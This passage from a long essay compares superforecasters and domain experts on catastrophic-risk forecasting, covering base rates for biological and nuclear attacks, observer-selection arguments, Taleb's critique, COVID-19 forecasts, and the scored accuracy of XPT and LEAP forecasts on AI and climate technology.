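Most forecasters counted only biological attacks deadly enough to meet the question's threshold, and left out failed or suspected ones. This gave a base rate of zero for most questions. The main exception was the question about a state attack killing at least 1,000 people, because Japan had used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but many forecasters doubted that anyone would want a weapon so hard to aim.

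Participants thus argued for a lower pandemic risk than the alarming historical record suggested, and started from an estimate of zero where they found no history of attacks. Both choices are defensible. Together they seem to reflect optimism about human defences more than strict use of base rates, which would have produced a much higher forecast for pandemics.

Forecasters had more trouble choosing a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the most common choice was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the bombings as one event. Some excluded the Second World War as an outlier, which reduced the count to zero. One team observed that these choices could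 change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

Some forecasters who began at zero used the *rule of three*, under which something that hasn't happened in n years has, with 95% confidence, an annual probability below about 3/n. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year, which would compound to about 95% by 2100, so almost any forecast is consistent with the rule.

Other forecasters counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. The result depends heavily on that guess. Twenty near misses with a 1% chance of war each would give an 18% chance of at least one war, while a 10% chance each would give 88%. The true number of near misses is also unknown, since governments may be keeping some secret.

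Forecasts of a nuclear attack were lower than the historical record alone would suggest. Laplace's rule, applied to the 77 years without a nuclear attack since 1945, gives a 9% chance of one by 2030. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by then at 4%, and the nuclear experts put it at 4.5%, though only about four of them answered. The two groups disagreed much more about events with less historical precedent. The experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (8% against 4%) and seven times theirs for extinction. Different readings of the base rate for nuclear attacks can't explain much of that disagreement, because the groups nearly agreed about attacks.

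On AI, both sides appealed to history. Hadshar quotes teams that gave low forecasts because earlier predictions of imminent AGI, including Ray Kurzweil's, had failed and because AI experts had a record of excessive optimism. People with higher forecasts pointed to decades of growth in computing power and to recent systems that had beaten expectations. Failed predictions and rising computing power are both legitimate reference classes, and starting from base rates doesn't settle which to use. The history of hype proved a poor guide to the next few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI progress in that period exceeded most participants' forecasts, especially the superforecasters'.

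Another popular argument for low forecasts relied little on frequencies. Teams thought it would be very hard to reduce the population below 5,000, since two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. One team thought that a hostile AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, likewise says that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, though it also predicts that technology will make more devastating weapons possible.

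This argument applies strongly to disasters that have to reach people one settlement at a time, but less to something that alters the whole planet. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and isolation would not protect anyone from that. Whether an AI could do this is an engineering question that counting past events cannot answer.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

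People can only observe a history in which humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers. If they are right, the base rates forecasters start from are too low.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) works through an example in which each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. If 1,000 planets went through one such period, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have eruptions, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. Survivors would therefore see an eruption rate of about 9%, when the true rate is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

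This seems to show that survivors should multiply what they observe by 5.5, but Thomas argues that it doesn't. Survivors know how many eruptions they have found, and they also know that they have lasted a long time, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common. Take people who look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. We can compare how likely that history is under two possible values for the chance of an eruption:

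- if the chance is 1/11, the probability of one eruption in a given period and none in the other ten is 1/11 × (10/11)¹⁰, or about 3.5%;
- if the chance is 1/2, it is (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.05%.

To get the full probability of their history, we multiply both figures by one in ten, the chance of living through the eruption. The multiplier cancels out, so the history remains about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption is 1/11. The survivors should therefore estimate the rate by counting, as they would with coin flips. An earlier forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, came to the same conclusion, though its author described it as extremely uncertain.

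Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could estimate the rate of eruptions from Earth's geology without worrying about survivorship. An Earthling studying the same rocks has essentially the same evidence, so the two should agree. Thomas acknowledges that this relies on disputed views about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance. The counting argument still seems right to me, at least for anyone who accepts that known chances should guide belief in the usual way.

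The dispute over observer selection hardly matters for nuclear war. Observer selection could hide a past extinction, but most nuclear wars would probably leave someone alive to record them. If humanity survived nine out of ten such wars, survivors would still observe at least nine-tenths of the true frequency.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the long record for a purpose it suits, which is to limit the risk from *natural* causes. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is

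e^(−μt)

If the annual risk of human extinction from non-human causes were about 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Over 78 years, these two upper limits come to about 0.6% and 0.09%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or 0.009% over 78 years. Superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT both put the risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other non-human causes at about 0.004% by 2100, which is below all three limits.

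Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about observer selection. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, any scientist would look back on a long history, however dangerous the world was. They tested several models of how long this takes. In the simplest, science can arise by chance in any year, and correcting for observer selection always less than doubles the limits. If extinction were common in this model, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would see a short history. A long history is uninformative only if science had to take about 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary, since surviving a long wait is evidence of a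 low extinction rate, so the limits hold on his view too.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the limits offer no such guarantee for nuclear or biological weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of those odds would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit for natural causes. Kennedy's odds were an impression, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. But anyone who cites 200,000 years of survival as evidence that AI or engineered pathogens are safe is ignoring how conditions have changed.

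The record is more useful for dangers that are partly natural. Someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases 14 to 870 times as dangerous as they used to be. That is a specific claim about travel, crowding and medicine that specialists could debate.

### Taleb's objection to probability forecasts

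Nassim Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for catastrophes because the harm involved is *fat-tailed*, meaning that a single extreme case can outweigh all the others. One world war can account for a large share of all the deaths in a long list of wars, so an average taken from decades without such a war would be far too low. A single probability also leaves out how bad a catastrophe could get. Two dangers might each have a 1% chance of killing more than ten million people, even if one could never kill more than 20 million and the other could kill everyone.

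In a 2022 paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest outcomes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts with short-run questions like those in the IARPA tournament, never to estimate the risk of extreme events. They think the two programs do different jobs. Better forecasting catches more real events for the same number of false alarms, while Taleb's advice is about how many false alarms to accept. That is a value judgment, and he advises accepting a great many when the whole system is at risk.

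They illustrate this with hypothetical figures based loosely on tournament results. To catch 84% of real events, superforecasters would raise false alarms for 50% of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters for 67%. That improvement is valuable when many of the events are real. But suppose only one threat in 1,000 is real. To have an 84% chance of catching it, superforecasters would raise about 500 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 670, and few governments would find either list useful.

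Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly this happens. This concession applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% estimate.

They counter that Taleb can't do without probabilities. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous and wants precaution only for dangers that can multiply through a whole system. But someone has to decide which stories about such dangers are plausible enough to act on. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. I think this is correct, and it leaves forecasters in an awkward position, because governments need at least rough probabilities to set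 priorities, but nobody has shown any skill at forecasting these events.

### Failed predictions of doom

Experts may make the opposite mistake and forget how often predictions of disaster have failed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. Religious leaders have predicted the end of the world many times. A superforecaster can reasonably group a new warning with these predictions and start from a low probability.

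The failure of past predictions of extinction is evidence about the risk, even though nobody would be around to record a success. The objection that such predictions are bound to have a perfect record of failure is the observer-selection argument again, and Thomas's answer applies here too. If 50 past predictions had each deserved a probability of 10%, humanity would have had only about a 0.5% chance of surviving them all, so our survival is good evidence that they deserved much less than 10% on average. But if each had deserved 0.1%, humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving all 50, so the failures can't show that a small risk is zero.

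The XPT's experts gave a median risk of extinction of 6% by 2100, which is less than 0.1% a year. If the risk had been that high every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 94% chance of surviving to 2022. The long list of failed predictions of doom is therefore a good reason to distrust someone who is nearly certain of doom, such as Yampolskiy with his 99%, but a much weaker reason to distrust the experts' median.

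People also prevent some disasters by acting on warnings, which can make the predictions look wrong. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Counting that as a failed prediction would penalise the scientists for giving a useful warning. A fairer test of experts would use warnings about disasters short of extinction, because people would survive to check the predictions. It would record the probability each expert gave, and treat separately the cases in which someone acted on the warning.

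## What did COVID-19 show about generalists and epidemiologists?

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a completed test of both groups on a rare, large disaster, because both made forecasts as it unfolded and the outcome is now known. In February 2020, when the main question was whether the outbreak would spread around the world, superforecasters badly underestimated it. Some epidemiologists gave clear warnings, but many of those who answered a survey that month underestimated it too. From about late April, when the task was to track an epidemic already under way, crowds of practised amateurs seem to have done about as well as epidemiologists, or slightly better. No study appears to have given superforecasters and epidemiologists the same questions in either phase.

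### A 3% forecast

On 28 January 2020, Good Judgment Inc's public website, Good Judgment Open, asked how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March (*How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported ...*, 2020). The WHO's count was then 2,798, and the highest of the five possible answers was "more than 200,000". The company's superforecasters, who answered separately from the public, gave that answer only a 3% chance on 20 February, according to Scott Alexander's essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). *New blog*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, adds that two weeks later they still saw no reason to change their minds. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March and was 234,073 the next day (WHO, 2020).

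A single miss is some evidence that a 3% forecast was unsound, but not proof. If events that superforecasters rate at 3% during a fast-moving epidemic really happen 20% of the time, a miss like this was about seven times as likely as it would be if they happened 3% of the time.

The consultancy Eurasia Group published some of the superforecasters' forecasts every week in *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). Their probability for a total between 100,000 and 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. According to the WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 19 March, the world took over three months to reach 100,000 cases and then 12 days to add another 100,000. The superforecasters were most confident just as the count began to climb steeply. On 13 March, after the WHO had declared a pandemic, they still gave only a 13% chance of more than 200,000 cases.

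The figures available that day pointed to a much higher chance. The count on 12 March was 125,288, up about 7,000 in a day, and Eurasia Group worked out that at this rate it would be around 190,000 by 20 March. But epidemics tend to grow by a percentage, not by a fixed number. An extra 7,000 cases was growth of about 5.9%, and eight more days of that gives

125,288 × 1.059⁸ ≈ 198,000

This is almost exactly on the threshold, and the daily increase had just risen from 5,000 to 7,000. A forecast near 50% would have been easier to defend than 13%. A mistake about compounding could explain the miss without normalcy bias. The forecasters had followed the outbreak for six weeks, so they were hardly ignoring it.

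In the superforecasters' defence, reported cases depend on testing as well as on the virus, and nobody knew how quickly countries would expand testing. The final count was only 17% above the top of the range they favored. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counted the forecast as a success, because in early February the superforecasters had predicted 100,000 to 200,000 cases and the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. The forecast was a good estimate of the outbreak's rough size, but it was wrong by the question's rules, and the superforecasters had given the right answer very little chance.

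Other forecasts from those weeks erred in the same direction. On 6 March the superforecasters gave a 51% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of negative growth from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, down from 78% in early February, according to Eurasia Group. Its economy shrank in each of the first two quarters of 2020. The question writers also underestimated the death toll. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked on 21 February about deaths by 1 June. Its highest answer option was "more than 5,500", and the count passed that by 15 March. But these misses all come from one pandemic, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of misses on unrelated events.

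### What epidemiologists expected that February

Several specialists gave early warnings. Gale (2020), in *'Vastly underestimated:' Coronavirus outbreak may infect 500,000 in Wuhan alone*, reported on 10 February that modelling at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine pointed to at least half a million infections in Wuhan. A few days later, Ira Longini, a WHO adviser, warned that two thirds of the world's population could catch the virus, according to Panorama.am's *Coronavirus could infect two-thirds of globe, research shows* (2020). A Harvard epidemiologist quoted in Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* thought a global pandemic likely.

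These warnings conveyed the danger far better than a 3% forecast. However, they concerned infections, not laboratory-confirmed cases, so someone could have accepted all of them and still doubted that the WHO would report 200,000 cases by 20 March. People also remember these warnings because they came true. BuzzFeed News' *Three Scenarios — From China Containment To Global Pandemic* described experts as making "wildly different predictions" and quoted Anthony Fauci, head of the US institute for infectious diseases, calling any prediction "ill-advised".

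A survey is a better guide to what epidemiologists thought, because it also includes people who weren't alarmed. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich, then both at the University of Massachusetts, ran their first survey of researchers who model infectious diseases from 18 to 20 February 2020 (McAndrew and Reich, 2020, *COVID19 expert survey*). One question, preserved in the slides of McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. Just over 60% of the experts said yes, Reich recalled in a March 2020 article, *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*. By 29 March the country had 139,061 confirmed cases.

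In the same three days that superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 200,000 cases worldwide, almost four in ten specialists did not expect the United States to have 100 cases six weeks later. The answers can't be scored against each other, because the superforecasters gave a probability while the experts had to say yes or no. An expert who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. But the experts had a much easier question, since the actual US count was about 1,400 times the threshold. If experts did better in this phase, it was because some of them recognized the danger and said so publicly, not because epidemiologists as a group forecast it well.

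### Next Sunday's cases and the year's deaths

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports the results of all 13 surveys, which ran until mid-May. McAndrew and Reich invited 72 experts, of whom 41 took part, and about 19 answered in a typical week. Every week the experts predicted how many US cases officials would have reported by Sunday, and the researchers averaged their probability distributions into a single forecast.

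The median of the combined forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, while the average error in the other nine was only 2.5%. This exaggerates how much the experts improved, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. For example, in the fifth survey, in mid-March, the experts' 80% range for 22 March ended at 24,180 cases. The true figure was 33,404, so their median must have been at least 28% too low.

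The task also became easier. The US count more than quadrupled in the week to 29 March, but grew by an average of about 70% a week over the next three weeks, so misjudging the growth rate led to smaller errors. Feedback may also have helped, since from 9 March McAndrew and Reich told the experts how their earlier predictions had turned out.

In each of the first five surveys, the median expert predicted the week's cases less accurately than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert gave. Combining the forecasts helped, as it usually does. The combined forecast beat at least half of the individual ones on 36 of 44 questions, and its 90% ranges contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest that this perfect record means the ranges were too wide.

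The experts did much better at judging how bad the year would be. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died and there was almost no data to extrapolate from, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802, and the experts' median was too low in every survey that asked about the year's deaths. But later in March, a model that the federal government was using predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

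They did this in the same survey in which they misjudged the following Sunday's cases. Predicting next week's count depends on details such as how many tests laboratories will process, while predicting the year's deaths depends more on how a respiratory virus moves through a population without immunity, which is what epidemiologists study. Knowing how a virus spreads is closer to what someone needs to forecast a global catastrophe.

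### Epidemiologists and the open crowds

By May, Metaculus users were answering some of the same questions as McAndrew and Reich's experts. Metaculus is an open crowd, not a group of superforecasters, but this is the nearest comparison available. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) gives both groups' forecasts from early May for US deaths by the end of the year. The experts' median was 256,000, with an 80% range from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus median was 197,000, with a range from 120,000 to 460,000. The experts' median was closer to the truth. Both ranges contained the outcome, but the Metaculus range was less than a third as wide, so the Metaculus forecast might well score better under a rule that rewards precision.

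The evidence on week-ahead forecasts is an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert ...*. The experts did somewhat better than Metaculus in the first direct comparison. According to an update, Metaculus users did better once more questions had closed, and one participant says that users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open were generally beating the expert surveys by late April or May. Nobody in the discussion presents a full set of scores.

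People usually explain a lead like this by saying that generalists are better at predicting human behavior. Marc Koehler of Good Judgment told Law that epidemiologists know best how a virus moves through a herd, but that forecasters excel when the herd consists of people who may or may not follow the rules. The forum participant who reported the crowds' lead doubts that this fully explains it. People take several days to develop symptoms and then more time to get tested and receive a result, so a new policy can hardly affect the case count within a week. Someone who predicts next week's count well must have a good idea of how many people are already infected, or of how testing is about to change. This objection seems right, and it suggests that attentive amateurs could match specialists on a technical question once plenty of data were available.

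### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in the UK, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the correct answer. The last two columns of the table show how often these ranges contained the correct answer.

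| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held | Public's ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

Only the first outcome is a direct count. The other three rely on a research team's later estimates of how often infections were fatal.

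On average, an expert's ranges contained the answer to 1.8 of the four questions, compared with the three expected of a well-calibrated person. Members of the public averaged 0.5, and the quarter of them who scored best on a numeracy test averaged 0.7, so being good with numbers didn't make up for lack of knowledge. Recchia and colleagues point out that some of the experts' advantage may have come simply from familiarity with early estimates of the fatality rate.

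The study is less useful for judging superforecasters. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists, compared with 65 statisticians and 44 mathematical modellers. The public had no forecasting practice, and Recchia and colleagues decline to conclude that experts would beat large groups of practised forecasters. The results show that expertise helps people who aren't trained forecasters, and that experts can still be badly overconfident. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from March 2020, healthcare workers also predicted better than other people but underestimated what was coming.

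### People against epidemiological models

Computer models are another way of using expert knowledge. Two studies led by Nikos Bosse compared them with human forecasters, first in Germany and Poland and then in the UK. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises both. People tended to predict COVID-19 cases better than the models, but the models' combined forecast was better for deaths. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only self-described experts, so it seems to reflect a difference between human judgment and models more than one between generalists and specialists.

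A likely reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can estimate the next few weeks' deaths from infections that have already happened. Future cases also depend on how people and governments behave, which is harder to model. These were short-range forecasts, as in most research of this kind. The questions in *Human Judgment Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, for example, mostly looked one to three weeks ahead.

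McAndrew and others also pooled forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment users with those of epidemiological modellers, then merged the result with computer models. When Recchia and colleagues described the project in 2021, nobody had yet evaluated the results systematically.

### Good Judgment's later forecasts

Good Judgment's superforecasters kept forecasting the pandemic, partly for a public series described in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The company's headlines include *92 Percent Chance of U.S. Deaths Exceeding 200,000, Superforecaster Says*. Deaths passed 200,000 in September 2020, but the headline has no date, and a confident forecast from August would be much less impressive than one from April. A company can also choose which forecasts to advertise. A fair assessment would list every forecast, with its date, and compare it with what epidemiologists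 were saying that day.

In June 2020, Tetlock, a co-founder of Good Judgment, told Law that the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger", but that talented amateurs seemed better at putting accurate probabilities on events once the crisis was under way. The evidence from February and from the open crowds roughly supports him, but there is too little of it to estimate how much better either group was.

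Law's article also describes a case where the expert was right about the later phase. In May, Fauci said there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Steve Roth, a superforecaster who had been ill with the virus and badly wanted a vaccine, thought this was unrealistic and expected one in mid-2021. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. Roth's doubt was reasonable, because vaccines had usually taken years to develop. He was giving his own opinion rather than a group forecast, but his doubt resembles the superforecasters' doubts about new nuclear safety measures.

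### How much does a pandemic reveal about extinction?

Forecasters in February 2020 could look up earlier influenza pandemics and the SARS outbreak of 2003. The virus already existed, and the question was how far it would spread within weeks. Forecasts of extinction by 2100, by contrast, mostly concern technologies or weapons that nobody has yet built or used in that way. COVID-19 also killed well under 1% of humanity, far below the XPT's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. A closer parallel would be forecasts made by both groups in 2010 of the chance that a pandemic would kill several million people within ten years.

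The early misses matter most for dangers that compound, because a forecaster who waits for large numbers before becoming concerned will be too late. The danger from an engineered pathogen would probably grow this way, but the danger from an asteroid wouldn't, and a nuclear war might end before anyone could revise a forecast.

COVID-19 also doesn't show that we should always believe the more alarmed group. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts and their models overestimated deaths instead. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven predictions that the review classed as best-case scenarios were still higher than the actual death toll.

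People also chose COVID-19 as a test because it became a pandemic, which favors whoever gave the higher probability. Suppose that 30 new outbreaks look equally threatening at first and one becomes a pandemic. One forecaster gives each a 3% chance and another gives each 30%. On the outbreak that becomes a pandemic, the first has a Brier score of 0.94 and the second 0.49 (lower is better), so the second looks much better. Over all 30, however, the first does better, averaging 0.03 against 0.10. To learn which group judges outbreaks better, researchers would also need both groups' forecasts for outbreaks that didn't become pandemics.

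## Which group has been more accurate so far?

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test than the pandemic had provided. It scored the XPT forecasts whose outcomes were known by the middle of that year, which covered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (each deadline apparently counts as a separate question). Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Experts did better on AI and superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Both groups also underestimated AI progress in many of the forecasts LEAP collected in 2025 and 2026.

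### A tie on the first 38 questions

The resolved questions were about biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Some asked for probabilities and others for quantities, such as the price of hydrogen, so the raw errors can't be added up. FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. If people miss the price of hydrogen by $3 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, someone who misses by $2 is one standard deviation better than average. FRI can average that result with the same person's results on nuclear weapons or AI.

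The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart on this scale, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Two equally skilled groups of 89 and 80 people would often differ by about 0.15 by chance, and FRI found no statistically significant differences. This fits Arb's conclusion from earlier studies that top forecasters have at most a small advantage over experts.

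Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of the gap may reflect effort, because XPT participants had months to think about the questions and argue with teammates.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. For questions like these, combining many people's forecasts matters much more than whether they are superforecasters or experts.

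### Why "nothing will change" is hard to beat

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to many of the questions being about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends.

The first rule, which predicts no change, has an advantage on questions where change is unlikely. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows these probabilities assigns 5% to each event, and the rule assigns 0%. If none happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0025 and the rule's is a perfect 0. If one happens, the forecaster does better, scoring 0.0925 to the rule's 0.1. But there is a 60% chance that none happens, so the rule usually beats the forecaster.

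The rule is useless for predicting anything new. It would have assigned a zero probability to AI winning a gold medal in the mathematics olympiad, and it assigns a zero probability to extinction in any year. Its success in the XPT mainly shows that the first 38 questions provided little evidence about who can foresee large changes.

Questions like these should also have favored superforecasters, who tend to expect less change than experts do. Yet they were only as accurate as the experts, partly because AI changed so much. There is weak evidence that the median of all participants' forecasts was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

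### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Participants in the XPT predicted how well AI would do on three standard tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long reading passages. Participants also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

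| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In every row, experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The four outcomes are closely related because the same advances in language models produced all of them, so anyone who underestimated those advances was bound to be wrong four times. If the outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The actual evidence in the experts' favor is much weaker than that, and perhaps not much stronger than the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 from a single row.

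Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, and here the superforecasters were closer.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On carbon capture, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. FRI recruited only nine climate specialists, so the experts' medians may be based on very few people's forecasts.

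In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The climate results fit AI Impacts' theory of selection, that people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it. The experts' accuracy about AI looks more like a result of knowledge, but progress was fast, so experts who were simply optimistic would have done well too. Two fields are too few to tell whether knowledge or optimism better explains the experts' forecasts.

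### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and its participants had already seen ChatGPT and its successors. The table compares some of these forecasts with what has happened since. They come from LEAP's own reports, except the revenue forecast, which comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes about AI and also forecasts for the panel.

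| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | By 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% reliability, in human working time | By the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
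| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | By the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was out of date within weeks. LEAP collected it between 20 November and 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. One reader pointed out that this meant five correct answers on only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost 7 points. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters were less cautious, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

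Mathematics produced the largest surprise. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and people had solved only one when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, a year after the survey closed, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd.

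Counting that solution as a success gives a 60% forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect the error in timing. If the annual chance were constant, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 6% in the first year. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. AI researchers had been further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

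Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. That ranking doesn't hold on every question. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to handle software tasks of 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4 hours, a trivial difference. Murphy and colleagues describe the two groups as largely aligned in the first LEAP surveys, with superforecasters expecting a little less progress. LEAP's early results therefore provide stronger evidence that nearly everyone underestimated progress than that either group was much more accurate.

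They also exaggerate how much everyone underestimated AI progress, because we can learn in 2026 that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but we can't learn that it was too high until 2030. If half of LEAP's long-range forecasts are too low and half are too high, the first ones proven wrong will all be too low, and anyone who checks the record early will conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI. Forecasters still seriously underestimated the jump on FrontierMath, but the full set of forecasts may look more balanced once the deadlines arrive.

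### How the misses happened

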